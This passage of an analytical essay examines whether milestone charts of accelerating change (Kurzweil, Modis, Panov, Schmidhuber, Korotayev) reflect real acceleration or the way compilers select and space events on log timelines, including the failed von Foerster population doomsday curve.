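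Merging also changed the dates of well-known events. The lists that give a date for the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs put it at 65 or 66 million years ago. On the canonical list, it shares an entry with the first primates, at 54.6 million years ago. The Cambrian explosion shares an entry with the first land plants, trees and reptiles, at 430 million years ago, which is 100 million years later than in Modis's own list. These shifts are small on a log scale, but they mean that the clean line in Kurzweil's fourth plot comes partly from averaging.

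Modis measured error by the spread of dates within each cluster. When a cluster had only one entry, as in the last 100 years, he arbitrarily assigned it the average error of the others. He warned that his statistical tests leave out some sources of uncertainty, such as unresolved disputes over dates.

### Complexity as the inverse of a gap

Modis set out to measure complexity, which he admitted nobody had defined satisfactorily or knew how to measure in practice. He began with the importance of a milestone, which he thought should rise with the complexity it adds and with the time the world then stays unchanged:

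importance = added complexity × time to the next milestone

Rearranged for milestone number i, this gives

ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

where ΔCᵢ is the added complexity, ΔTᵢ is the gap to the next milestone and I is importance. He then assumed that I is the same for every milestone. Added complexity becomes the inverse of the gap, so halving the gap doubles the complexity by definition.

With I set to 1, agriculture adds 1/6,093 of a unit and the milestone of 1950 adds 1/45, or 135 times as much. The origin of life adds one two-billionth, so the 1950 milestone counts for 44 million times as much complexity. In Modis's data the values stay very low until the apes appear, more than three billion years after life began, although he remarked that the very low early values agree with the accepted view that there was no complex matter before life. The formula measures how closely the listed events follow one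 another, and calling the result complexity adds no information about organisms or societies.

To defend treating milestones as equally important, Modis appealed to Pareto's rule, by which 20 percent of milestones would account for 80 percent of the complexity. He argued that if a list includes only the top events, they will all be very important and the differences between them comparatively small. But applying the rule again within the top 20 percent gives 4 percent of all milestones 64 percent of the complexity, which suggests that a few milestones on the list would be far more important than the rest.

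The assumption also let Modis put long and short lists on one scale. If one author names twice as many events as another for the same period, each event must matter less, so he adjusted the lists until their totals matched over the periods they shared. He then reported good agreement between them. The adjustment guarantees that the lists match in overall level, but not that their values rise at the same rate, so only the similar slopes are evidence that the lists agree.

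His own graph looks different from Kurzweil's because its horizontal axis shows each milestone's place in the sequence (first, second, third) instead of its age. He preferred this because recent milestones are too close together on a time axis to fit the curves he wanted.

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) uses a shorter list of 14 milestones since the domestication of fire. The latest is AI, which Modis treats as comparable in importance to the Internet. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) again covers the period from fire to AI and adds an analogy with thermodynamics. The method requires deciding at the outset how much AI matters compared with earlier inventions, which is a question such a study might be expected to answer.

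### Panov's biospheric revolutions

Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, drew up a similar list in *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005), but he wanted to estimate how long chemical evolution took before life began, by extending the rhythm of later evolution backwards. He looked for "biospheric revolutions", or phase transitions between one stage of life on Earth and the next, and treated civilisation as part of the biosphere.

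Panov's list has 19 revolutions. The first eleven are the origin of life, the oxygen crisis of 1.5 billion years ago, the Cambrian explosion, the rise of reptiles, of mammals and of apes, the first hominids, and four stages of Stone Age culture that end with the Neanderthals. The other eight fall within the last 40,000 years. Panov took the human part largely from two Russian scholars, Igor Diakonov and Sergey Kapitza, who had each divided all of history into periods on a single principle. He wrote that there is "no exact method" for selecting the revolutions and offered the list as a hypothesis. He also thought the dates could move by up to 30 percent, which is at most about a sixth of a division on a log scale.

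In the 2005 paper, Panov numbered the transitions along the horizontal axis and plotted the time from each one to an end date on a logarithmic vertical axis. The dots form a straight line if each phase is shorter than the one before by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67. He let the fit determine the end date instead of assuming it was the present. In an earlier version, which Korotayev describes, he plotted the number of transitions per year, calculated as one divided by the gap in years between transitions. Apart from a constant, this is what Modis called complexity.

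Korotayev corresponded with both men and reports that neither knew of the other's work. He found no source in common between Modis's paper and the Russian version of Panov's, in which 18 of the 30 references are to Russian works. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, with few close matches. Only the origin of life has nearly the same name and date in both lists. This independence makes Panov's list a much better check on Modis than the 15 lists in Kurzweil's chart, though both men were looking back from about 2000.

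### Schmidhuber's lifetimes

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber began with the history of computing, where he saw the intervals between breakthroughs roughly halve. He counted two centuries from the first mechanical calculator to Charles Babbage's programmable design, one century from there to the theory and first working machines of the 1930s and 1940s, and another half-century to the World Wide Web. His *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* extended the idea to the whole history of modern humans. He set the point of convergence, which he called Ω (omega), at 2040 and counted back from it in human lifetimes of 80 years. His dates fall 2^9 (512) lifetimes before Ω, then 2^8, 2^7 and so on, and he named developments for each that would fill a major chapter in a history book.

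The table converts all three lists to calendar dates for the period they share.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Schmidhuber | Panov | Modis, canonical list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC: humans spread from Africa | 38,000 BC: advanced hunting tools, art | 33,800 BC: rock art |
| 256 | 18,400 BC: bow and arrow | – | 17,200 BC: ways of starting fire |
| 128 | 8200 BC: agriculture | 10,000–7000 BC: agriculture | 9000 BC: agriculture |
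| 64 | 3100 BC: writing | 4000–3000 BC: states, writing | 2900 BC: wheel, writing |
| 32 | 520 BC: Greek democracy and science | 750 BC: empires, new thinkers | 440 BC: democracy, Buddha |
| 16 | 760: printing in China, spread of Islam | 500: start of the Middle Ages | 560: decimals, fall of Rome |
| 8 | 1400: Mongol Empire, Renaissance | 1500: printing, manufacture | 1461: Renaissance, printing |
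| 4 | 1720: Enlightenment, steam engines | – | 1775: Industrial Revolution |
| 2 | 1880: electricity, combustion engines | 1830: steam and electricity | 1900: modern physics, cars |
| 1 | 1960: computers, spacecraft, DNA | 1950: information revolution | 1950: DNA, transistor |
| 1/2 | 2000: personal computers, the Web | – | 1995: Internet, human genome |

The lists agree well on agriculture and writing, which any history of civilisation would include, but less on what happened around 18,000 BC. Schmidhuber lists the bow and arrow, Modis lists ways of starting fire, and Panov lists no revolution between 38,000 BC and the beginning of agriculture.

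On a milestone plot that counts back from 2040, Schmidhuber's dates form a straight line because each gap is exactly half the time remaining, so the line is not evidence of acceleration. A close match between the events and the dates could be evidence, but Schmidhuber allowed each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent" of its distance from 2040. Even at exactly 10 percent, the permitted ranges cover about 30 percent of the whole period. Some entries include events outside these ranges. The entry for 1400, for example, includes the Reformation, which began in 1517, an error of 18 percent.

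Schmidhuber advised readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see Ω, so he thought he might be noticing the patterns that suited him and ignoring the rest. He also wondered whether lists like his merely reflect how people remember the past.

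## Whether choosing the events creates the acceleration

If Schmidhuber's suspicion is right, the straight line on a milestone plot reflects how people choose the milestones, and the events themselves could have come at almost any pace. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen.

### Even spacing on a log timeline

A timeline from the origin of life to the Internet has too little room for recent events, so people usually draw it on a log scale. In *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blogger worked out what happens when someone spaces events evenly along such a timeline.

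Let t₁ be the age of one event and t₂ the age of the next. Equal distances on a log scale stand for equal ratios, so even spacing means that t₁/t₂ is the same number, r, for every pair of neighbours. The gap between them is then

t₁ − t₂ = t₁ × (1 − 1/r)

Each gap is therefore a fixed fraction of the event's age. If events took place 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, r is 10 and the gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each 90 percent of the age. Taking logarithms gives

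log(gap) = log(age) + log(1 − 1/r)

On a milestone plot this is a straight line with a slope of one, and r determines only how far the line lies below the diagonal where gap and age are equal. The derivation works for any events.

The blogger checked it against Modis's milestones by plotting the gaps between them against their ages on linear axes. A straight line accounted for 70 percent of the variation (R-squared of 0.7). This is a weak test, because a few very old events dominate any fit on linear axes. Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to the merged list and got an R-squared of 0.999.

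In the merged list, every gap from the Milky Way onwards is between 34 and 90 percent of the event's age. These percentages differ by less than a factor of three, while the ages span more than eight powers of ten, so any list with gaps in this range would give an R-squared above 0.99. Even events scattered at random along a log timeline would give about 0.97. A near-perfect fit therefore confirms that the milestones are spread fairly evenly over a log scale, but it doesn't show why they are spread that way.

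The blogger's explanation assumes only that list-makers want to cover a very long period and include recent events that matter to their readers. Their lists then appear to show acceleration because we group older events together. Someone living in 1600 might have named as many world-changing events from the previous century as we would from the twentieth. We reduce the sixteenth century to "the Reformation" but list radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the Internet separately.

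### What the endpoints force

Some of the slope is unavoidable. The gap between an event and the next one cannot exceed the event's age, so long gaps can occur only in the distant past. Short gaps can occur at any time, but the plot shows few in the distant past because the list-makers chose few old events that were close together.

The average ratio between the ages of successive milestones also depends on how many are listed. Modis's 28 milestones run from the Big Bang, about 15 billion years ago, to the Internet, to which he gave an age of five years. Age falls by a factor of three billion in 27 steps, and the 27th root of three billion is 2.2. On average, each milestone has to be 2.2 times as old as the next, whatever happened in between.

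The same calculation almost reproduces the factor of 2.67 by which each of Panov's phases is shorter than the one before. His 19 revolutions run from four billion years ago to 1950, so the age of the events falls by a factor of 80 million in 18 steps, or 2.75 per step. Panov called his factor the coefficient of acceleration of historical time, but nearly all of it follows from where he started, where he stopped and how many revolutions he listed. With twice as many steps between the same endpoints, the factor would have been about 1.7.

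However, an average does not determine the size of each step. If a chronicler records one event every 100 years for 10,000 years, all the gaps are 100 years and the dots form a level row. The events' ages still fall from 10,000 years to 100, but the first step reduces the age by 1 percent and the last step halves it. A list can therefore begin long ago and end recently without showing acceleration, and parts of Sagan's Cosmic Calendar form level rows like this.

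A list of evenly spaced events, 45 years apart like the last two in Modis's list, would need about 90 million entries to reach back to the origin of life. A list of 28 that includes both the first cells and the Internet must skip most of the past. It could do so in one leap, from the Cambrian explosion to agriculture, and give the last 10,000 years twenty entries, but real lists spread their omissions much more evenly. Either major events really were that rare in the distant past, or the compilers applied a stricter standard to older periods, and the plot looks the same in both cases.

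### Choosing points to fit a curve

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, suspected more deliberate selection. At an event in Atlanta where both spoke, Kurzweil had shown a series of accelerating histories, including one from the Cambrian explosion to modern technology, "as if these were all of a kind". Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fitted the curves he wanted.

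Lanier offered two curves of his own. The first starts with Sputnik and continues through the Apollo programme and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s. Extending it would suggest that space exploration was winding down, an argument he had heard from opponents of NASA's budget. He considered the extrapolation meaningless and thought Kurzweil's reasoning was essentially similar.

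The second curve tracks the growing range of people and animals whose interests society takes seriously. Its points include the American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights struggle, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. The Civil War began 85 years after 1776, American women won the vote nationally 59 years after that, and the Civil Rights Act followed after another 44. Several other movements then gained strength within about a decade. By Lanier's account, the curve seemed headed for a singularity in about 1969, and many people of that generation were depressed when it didn't arrive.

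These curves have only a handful of points and cover two centuries at most, so they don't refute a plot that covers billions of years. But they show that accelerating series are easy to find and that real acceleration can stop. Lanier's main example of this was the dinosaurs. Competition drove many of them to grow larger, probably at an increasing rate, but the growth didn't continue indefinitely. Kurzweil saw the history of life as a single process, while Lanier saw many local bursts of exponential growth, each of which ran into a limit or gave way to something else.

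### A historian in 1525

Schmidhuber pointed out that all of Kurzweil's historians were contemporaries and might therefore share a bias. He imagined a historian writing in 1525. Western printing had begun around 1444, Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had started about 24 years later. If the gaps kept halving, the next would be 12 years, then 6, then 3, and the dates would converge on about 1540. The historian would probably have found other recent events to support the pattern, most of which we have since forgotten.

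Schmidhuber suggested that each generation might see this because people and societies may give equal amounts of memory to intervals that get exponentially longer the further back they lie. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would get as much space as the period from four to eight lifetimes ago, although the second is twice as long. If a history book were written this way, with one major event per chapter, its events would be evenly spaced on a log timeline. When plotted, they would form the straight line of the milestone plot and always converge on the date of writing. Schmidhuber thought this might be why there have always been plenty of prophets who say that the end is near.

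He offered the rule as a question and had no measurements of memory or of history books to support it. His historian is also imaginary, and with only three events the halving could be a coincidence. But the rule explains why the convergence should fall within the lifetime of the person who draws the chart, which a real acceleration doesn't explain.

A related problem is that evidence decays. Kurzweil appealed to common sense when he wrote that, fifty thousand years ago, not much happened in a thousand years. What survives from that time is mostly stone and bone, and archaeologists can rarely date it to within a century. If people then invented a better way to tie knots, preserve food or settle disputes, we would probably never know. Lost evidence must explain some of the apparent lack of events in the distant past, but nobody can measure how much.

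### More people, more milestones

Eleven days before the article on log timelines, the same blogger had proposed a different explanation, that the acceleration is real but comes from population growth. *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006) compares the rate of Modis's milestones over the last two thousand years with the growth of world population. On a log-log chart the two lines have the same slope, so the ratio between them stays roughly constant, at the figure given in the title. More people have more ideas, which explains the acceleration without Kurzweil's assumption that complexity feeds on itself.

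If complexity drives the acceleration, milestones should keep coming faster, but if population drives it, the acceleration should stop when population growth slows, as it has since the early 1970s. The blogger thought the same reasoning might apply to Moore's law, whose pace could be due to exponential growth in chip investment.

Korotayev found the same match using equations. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that world population from AD 1 to 1958 closely followed a hyperbola. In Korotayev's version, population in billions is about 215/(2027 − year). His fit to Modis's milestones gives about 2.05/(2029 − year) milestones a year. Dividing the milestone rate by the population gives about one milestone per century per billion people, half the blogger's figure but just as constant. Korotayev attributes both curves to a feedback in which new technology supports more people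 and more people invent more technology.

He also cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin, who found that population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next. The intervals between revolutions shrank by a similar factor. But both factors would have been smaller if Panov had recognised more revolutions in the same period.

This points to a serious weakness in the population argument. Until the 1970s, population was roughly inversely proportional to the time remaining until the 2020s. On any list whose milestones are evenly spaced on a log scale, the rate of milestones is inversely proportional to the time before the list-maker's present. For lists compiled around 2000, these two periods are almost the same except in recent decades. The curves would therefore match even if the spacing came entirely from the list-makers' choice of events, so the match is no evidence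 that population produces milestones. The blogger recognised that the two explanations overlapped and didn't try to separate them, but guessed that population was the main influence in historical times.

At least one part of human history, population growth, accelerated for thousands of years by a measure that doesn't depend on picking events. The population figures for early centuries are rough, but a census counts everyone by the same rule, and nobody chose the totals because they seemed important. Population can't explain the older milestones, such as the first flowering plants, which appeared before there were people.

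### A count that showed a decline

Jonathan Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, used a far longer list and reached the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil. Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a reference book on the history of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He divided the number of events in each year by world population and called the result the rate of innovation.

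The rate rose until the nineteenth century and then fell throughout the twentieth. A modified bell curve fitted to the data peaks in 1873. Huebner compared this with the number of US patents granted to US residents, divided by the US population. That series peaked in 1916 and has fallen overall since, with an upswing in the 1990s. He concluded that technology was about 85 percent of the way to an economic limit, or perhaps a limit of the human brain. By his curve, innovation per person would drop in 2024 below its highest level during the Dark Ages, though he didn't mean to predict the exact year.

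The decline depends on dividing by population. Huebner noted that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but that population had grown by a larger factor. Multiplying his fitted curve by population gives just over 20 events a year in 1873, about 41 around 1980 and 36 in 2000. Kurzweil's claim was about the pace of change, which depends on this total. The rate per head measures how productive the average person is, so a fall in it doesn't contradict his claim.

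The totals are still a problem for the milestone plot. If events arrived at a rate of 2.05/(2029 − year), as in Korotayev's fit, they should have become more than five times as frequent between 1873 and 2000, but in Huebner's curve they became less than twice as frequent. His results also conflict with the population theory, which predicts a constant number of events per person. One possible reason is that a list of thousands includes many minor events, which may follow a different pattern from the few that Modis would call milestones.

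A long list also depends on its compiler's judgement. Bunch and Hellemans have 37 entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, although only the first flight demonstrated a new kind of vehicle. Huebner reasonably argued that removing such entries would make the decline steeper, but their inclusion means the book applied a lower standard to recent events, so its counts for different centuries aren't strictly comparable. The patent series has a similar flaw because, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, patent laws changed a great deal over the period.

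Huebner's critics disagreed about how to interpret the numbers. A review quoted on the discussion site MetaFilter, in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), suggests that human-initiated innovation levels off as incomes rise, because people turn to personal growth once technology satisfies most of their needs. Someone who expects a singularity could add that machines are taking over innovation and that lists of human achievements leave out their contributions. That may be true, but then such lists could not be used to check the acceleration.

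Modis took a middle position. According to *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005), he agreed with Huebner that exponential change couldn't last, but expected a long, slow decline mirroring the climb. *Singularity Schtick*, a sceptical column in Scientific American, says Huebner's peak could be 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure, and calls Huebner "as kooky as Kurzweil".

Other lists support Huebner's result. According to the Adam Smith Institute, the researcher Woodley found in 2012 that Huebner's figures correlated at 0.865 with those in *Human Accomplishment*, Charles Murray's survey of achievement in the arts and sciences. Anyone who accepts agreement between lists as proof of acceleration would also have to give some weight to this agreement about a decline.

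### Do fifteen lists agree?

Kurzweil responded to the charge of selection by arguing that 15 lists show the same trend. This answers one form of the charge fairly well, because even if he had chosen his own events to fit the line, he couldn't have chosen those in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or on Sagan's calendar.

The harshest criticism of the argument came from Modis, who had collected the data. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he wrote that he had tried to find independent sources but "did not succeed very well". The other 12 lists had strongly influenced both his own list and the dates he assigned to Boyer's. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The fifteenth list was the average of 13 others, so Kurzweil had counted the same evidence twice. Modis also noted that most of the lists covered only part of the timeline, with each specialist concentrating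 on one field.

Twelve lists remain after removing the average, Modis's own list and Boyer's. They all date from the last decades of the twentieth century, and the sources Modis consulted were all in English. The lists' authors relied on much the same fossils and textbooks. Modis observed in 2002 that most of them wanted to put events into perspective for a modern audience, and an author with that aim would include fewer events from the distant past. Combining many lists preserves any bias that all the authors share, although it cancels errors that differ between lists, such as conflicting dates for the first use of fire.

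Panov's list is a better test because it shares no sources with Modis's. Korotayev fitted each list with a power law in which the rate of milestones is proportional to 1/(T − t)^β, where T is the date at which the rate becomes infinite. If β is one, the curve is an ordinary hyperbola. He found a β of 1.003 for Modis's list and 1.01 for Panov's, and the two values of T were only two years apart. Korotayev had doubted both men's choice of events, but he writes that this agreement persuaded him to take their calculations seriously.

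But any list of events spaced evenly on a log timeline gives a β of one. If two people space their events this way, their exponents will agree even if they have no events in common. The two lists have few close matches for long stretches, yet they follow the same curve throughout. We'd expect this if Modis and Panov supplied the spacing themselves. It's also possible that history contains many events of similar importance, which really did become more frequent, and that they picked different samples of them. We can't tell from the exponents which explanation is right.

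A simpler reason for the agreement about T is that the most recent milestones on the two lists have similar dates. Moving T by twenty years makes almost no difference to milestones thousands of years old, so the last few entries largely determine it. Both lists have a milestone in 1950. Modis's next is the Internet in 1995, and Panov calculated his last gap from the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, so the final gaps are 45 and 41 years.

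Leonid Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, made a third list by dividing the last 40,000 years into phases of technological production. A hyperbola fits this list too, with an R-squared of 0.99, but it becomes infinite in the early twenty-second century, about a hundred years later than the curves for the other two lists. Their theory divides each great era into six phases and assumes that the relative lengths of these phases stay about the same from one era to the next, so some of the regularity was in the scheme before they fitted any curve.

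### How to tell acceleration from selection

Old lists could provide the clearest evidence, because the two explanations predict different gaps between the events in them. If history really accelerates towards about 2029, as in Korotayev's fit to Modis's list, a historian in 1525 who applied today's standards would have found long gaps that shrank slowly. If people space events by their distance from the present, the gaps should have shrunk almost to nothing by 1525. The table assumes that each gap is half the time remaining before the point of convergence.

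| Event in the year | Gap in years if history converges on 2029 | Gap in years if lists converge on the date of writing, 1525 |
|---|---|---|
| 525 | 752 | 500 |
| 1025 | 502 | 250 |
| 1325 | 352 | 100 |
| 1425 | 302 | 50 |
| 1500 | 265 | 13 |

For an event in 1500, the predictions differ by a factor of twenty, far more than any dispute over dates. A researcher could plot the major events listed in world chronicles and universal histories, which survive from many centuries. The comparison would be imperfect, because medieval chroniclers often cared more about kings and saints than about inventions, and they believed the world was only a few thousand years old. But if lists from 1200, 1500 and 1800 each converged on the date they were written, it would be very hard to defend the modern plot as a record of history.

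In another test, historians could rank the most important events between, say, 1000 BC and AD 1000 without having to connect them to modern life. If the events they chose still became more frequent at the rate the hyperbola predicts, the need to include recent events couldn't be the reason. The test would remove only that source of bias, since historians would still know more about later centuries than earlier ones.

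A third approach is to choose the events by a fixed rule. Kurzweil came close to this when he measured how long technologies took to reach a quarter of the population in advanced countries. The threshold is the same for the telephone and the World Wide Web, but someone still has to choose the technologies. *Measuring Innovation over the Long Run*, by the economists Bryan Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), avoids that choice by comparing the texts of patents. The asset manager Pictet, which built on their work, describes the method as looking for documents that differ from earlier ones but resemble later ones. The difference indicates that an idea was new, and the resemblance indicates that others took it up.

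Rules of this kind don't always show acceleration. Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation* describes a study in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents published since the Second World War, which reported that innovation had fallen by at least 90 percent. That figure is an average per document, and the number of documents grew enormously over that period, so breakthroughs may not have become rarer in total. As with Huebner's data, the answer depends on whether we ask how fast the world changes or how much each contribution adds.

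Fixed rules for choosing events also work only for periods with suitable records. US patents began in 1790, so they cover only the last three of Modis's 28 milestones. A method that scores patents by their resemblance to later ones can't yet score the newest, and the latest gaps between events matter most to a claim that history is about to converge.

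## What happens when the milestone line is extended

The dots on Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" stop at the personal computer, about thirty years before his 2005 book appeared. In September 2005, the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the previous month in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*. The extended line implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Drum already agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming and objected only to this chart. He asked why the Singularity wasn't then "right on our doorstep", when Kurzweil expected it forty years later.

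The figure of a week depends on where Drum stopped extending the line. On a straight diagonal, the gap between one event and the next is a roughly fixed share of the first event's age, so an event one month old should be followed by another within a week or two. If he had continued the line to the previous day, the gap would have been a few hours. A log axis can be extended indefinitely because each new division covers only nine tenths of the remaining time.

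Drum also wrote that the chart "cheats" by stopping so early. That was unfair, because each dot shows the time until the next event, and the World Wide Web, the last entry on Kurzweil's list, had no next event. But the line can still be extended past the Web. If the Web dates from about 1991 and each gap takes half the time left before 2005, the next paradigm shift was due in 1998, and others in 2001, 2003 and 2004. Eight or nine shifts should have followed the Web by the time the gaps had shrunk to about a week, but Kurzweil's list has none.

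### Was the singularity always near?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly discussed Drum's version of the chart in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argued that any log-log graph of a function will show a singularity at time zero, which on this chart is the present. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, the line would have converged on 1800. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a phantom that moves with the observer, and that people in 3006 will still see one approaching.

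Kelly's claim is true of a chart whose dots form a straight diagonal, but not of every log-log graph. Evenly spaced events form a level row, and exponentially accelerating events don't converge on the present either. If the gaps between events halve every fifty years and have now reached ten years, the dots level off at a gap of ten years. Kelly, like Kurzweil, called the growth on the chart exponential, but only hyperbolic growth has the property he described.

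The Franklin example also assumes that people in 1800 would have spaced their milestones by distance from 1800, as we may space ours by distance from today. If history had been converging on about 2029, Franklin's dots would have bent away from the diagonal, as would those of the historian of 1525. The gap between an event 300 years old and the next milestone would have been 88 percent of the event's age instead of half. Kelly offered no list from Franklin's time to show that the line would have been straight. He may well be right about how people choose milestones, but the geometry of log-log paper doesn't prove it.

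Kelly's argument was stronger for linear charts, where the apparent knee of an exponential curve moves as the chart is extended. He reproduced drawings by Philip Winston in which adding ten more years of growth makes the part that had looked vertical look flat.

### What Kurzweil's reply saved and what it cost

Kurzweil answered Drum by email and Kelly in a May 2006 essay, where he called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He explained that a log scale counting years back from the present cannot show the future, and that the plot was only meant to show that paradigm shifts had sped up in the past. He said a forecaster could extend a straight line if the time axis was linear, but would still have to check that new technologies could sustain the growth. For forecasts, he recommended his chart of adoption times, which runs from the telephone to the mobile phone.

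He agreed with Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that its effects differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, doubled three times from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed the world. This is a good answer to the problem of the moving knee because it uses something outside the curve, the number of people affected, to explain why one stretch matters more than another.

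The reply also means that the absence of a flood of inventions in 2005 doesn't count against Kurzweil's forecast of a Singularity in 2045, because he based that forecast on computing trends plotted against linear time. But the reply leaves the milestone plot with a much smaller role than its title suggests. If the "countdown" can't be extended, it doesn't lead to a date or give any reason to think that the acceleration will continue.

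His rule also doesn't address Drum's criticism, because Drum extended the line over the thirty years before 2005, which the axis covers, rather than into the future. The line was wrong over those years. The problem with Kurzweil's plot is that it measures time from the present, not that it uses a log scale. A power law can be extended on log-log paper as easily as an exponential on a semi-log chart, provided that time is measured from a date that the data support.

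By his own rule, he can't extend the plot even when its time axis is linear, because the dots don't fall along a straight line. The only chart left to extend is the one of adoption times, which covers a handful of technologies and little more than a century.

### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

Korotayev converted the gaps in Modis's merged list into rates, as Panov had done with his own list, so the 45-year gap after 1950 became a rate of 0.022 milestones a year. He then looked for the end date that brought the rates closest to a straight line on a log-log plot. The best date was 2029, which gives a rate of 2.054/(2029 − t) milestones a year in year t. That is about one milestone per century around 1829, one per thousand years around AD 29 and one per ten thousand years around 18,000 BC.

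An exponential and a hyperbola differ in how the acceleration depends on the rate. With y for the rate and k for a constant, the equations are

exponential: dy/dt = ky

Korotayev's hyperbola: dy/dt = y²/2.054

When the rate doubles, its acceleration doubles on an exponential curve but quadruples on a hyperbola, so the hyperbola becomes infinite at a finite date. Korotayev drew both curves through the milestones and found that the exponential fit badly. He was surprised that Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential, because Kurzweil's own illustration of a mathematical singularity, a few pages after the milestone plots, has the same hyperbolic shape as the curve that fits them.

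The hyperbola's R-squared of 0.999 is weak evidence. Both variables come from the same dates, and any list of events spaced fairly evenly on a log scale scores above 0.99. The high value also hides large errors. Korotayev's formula puts the next milestone 102 million years after the first mammals, compared with 71 million in the list. For the first stone tools, the formula gives 1.1 million years and the list gives 1.6 million. Errors of this proportion matter little for the distant past, but they could make a forecast of the next milestone wrong by many years.

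Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, applied his method to transitions in the universe after the Big Bang, which became rarer over time. He obtained an even better fit, with an R-squared of 0.999996, but to a hyperbola that falls instead of rising. He saw a deep symmetry between cosmic and earthly evolution. A simpler explanation is that events spaced evenly on a log scale always produce such a curve. It rises if whoever lists the events counts back from the present and falls if they count forward from the Big Bang.

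The end date is much less certain than the R-squared suggests. Korotayev's method gives 2027 for Panov's list, but Panov calculated 2004 from the same events. Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 from another series. In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams made two similar calculations, which gave 1921 and 2025.

### The population curve reaches its date

Korotayev thinks 2029 marks a change from acceleration to slowing, not the point at which milestones become infinitely frequent. His main reason is what happened to von Foerster's 1960 population hyperbola, whose end date was 13 November 2026.

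Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives the model behind it as

dN/dt = a₀N^(1+k)

where N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants. If k is zero, growth per person is constant and the population grows exponentially. Von Foerster's best fit had k close to one, so growth per person rose in proportion to the population. He reasoned that people who communicate can work together against nature, so that larger numbers improve their chances. The solution is a hyperbola.

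*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The calculated date had an error of five and a half years either way.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date by applying the formula to the population figures of their own times. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Napoleon would therefore have expected the curve to end in about the twenty-first century, while Kelly's Franklin, at almost the same time, saw history converging on his own day. When a quantity really grows hyperbolically, observers in different centuries find roughly the same end date.

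On November 13, 2026, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The formula gives 179 billion for a year earlier. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Its growth actually peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and the birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960.

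Writers disagree by about thirty years on when population stopped following the curve. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* puts the break in the mid-1960s and Korotayev puts it in the early 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to falter around 1993. As late as 1987, Umpleby published an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

The formulas' different constants explain much of the disagreement. For 1994, the 1960 formula gives 5.6 billion people and Korotayev's version, 215/(2027 − t), gives 6.5 billion. The real figure was about 5.7 billion. Population fell visibly behind Korotayev's higher curve from the 1970s, but met the 1960 curve only in the 1990s. The growth rate is a better guide than either total, because hyperbolic growth means that this rate keeps rising. It stopped doing so in the 1960s, but anyone who checked only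 the totals could have missed the break for three decades.

Cohen attributes the failure to von Foerster not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the formula but less true of the paper. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points out that von Foerster didn't believe in his doomsday and discussed a "people-stat", a social mechanism that would keep the population within bounds.

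Korotayev infers that the acceleration of milestones has also begun to slow, decades before 2029. The hyperbola must break before its end date, since no rate can become infinite. But the milestone list can't show whether it has already broken, because only one entry, the Internet in 1995, falls after the early 1970s. His evidence for the slowdown comes from population and from studies of economic and technical growth. In an interview with HSE University, he said a new wave of acceleration would begin in 2030, whereas his reading of the hyperbola implies a slowdown around then. He also said that a singularity had already occurred in 2018 and that the new wave would reach its own in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years.

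### Modis's two curves

Modis, whose list Korotayev used, built the slowdown into his curve. He argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that natural growth follows a logistic curve, in which the growth rate is proportional both to what has already grown and to what remains before a ceiling. The early part of the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. He calculates that the two differ by 15 percent once the logistic reaches 13 percent of its ceiling.

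The ceiling is therefore hard to estimate from early data, as Modis's own work on population shows. A logistic fitted to the figures since 1950 reaches about 9 billion in 2040 and then levels off. When he fitted one to the figures since the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent.

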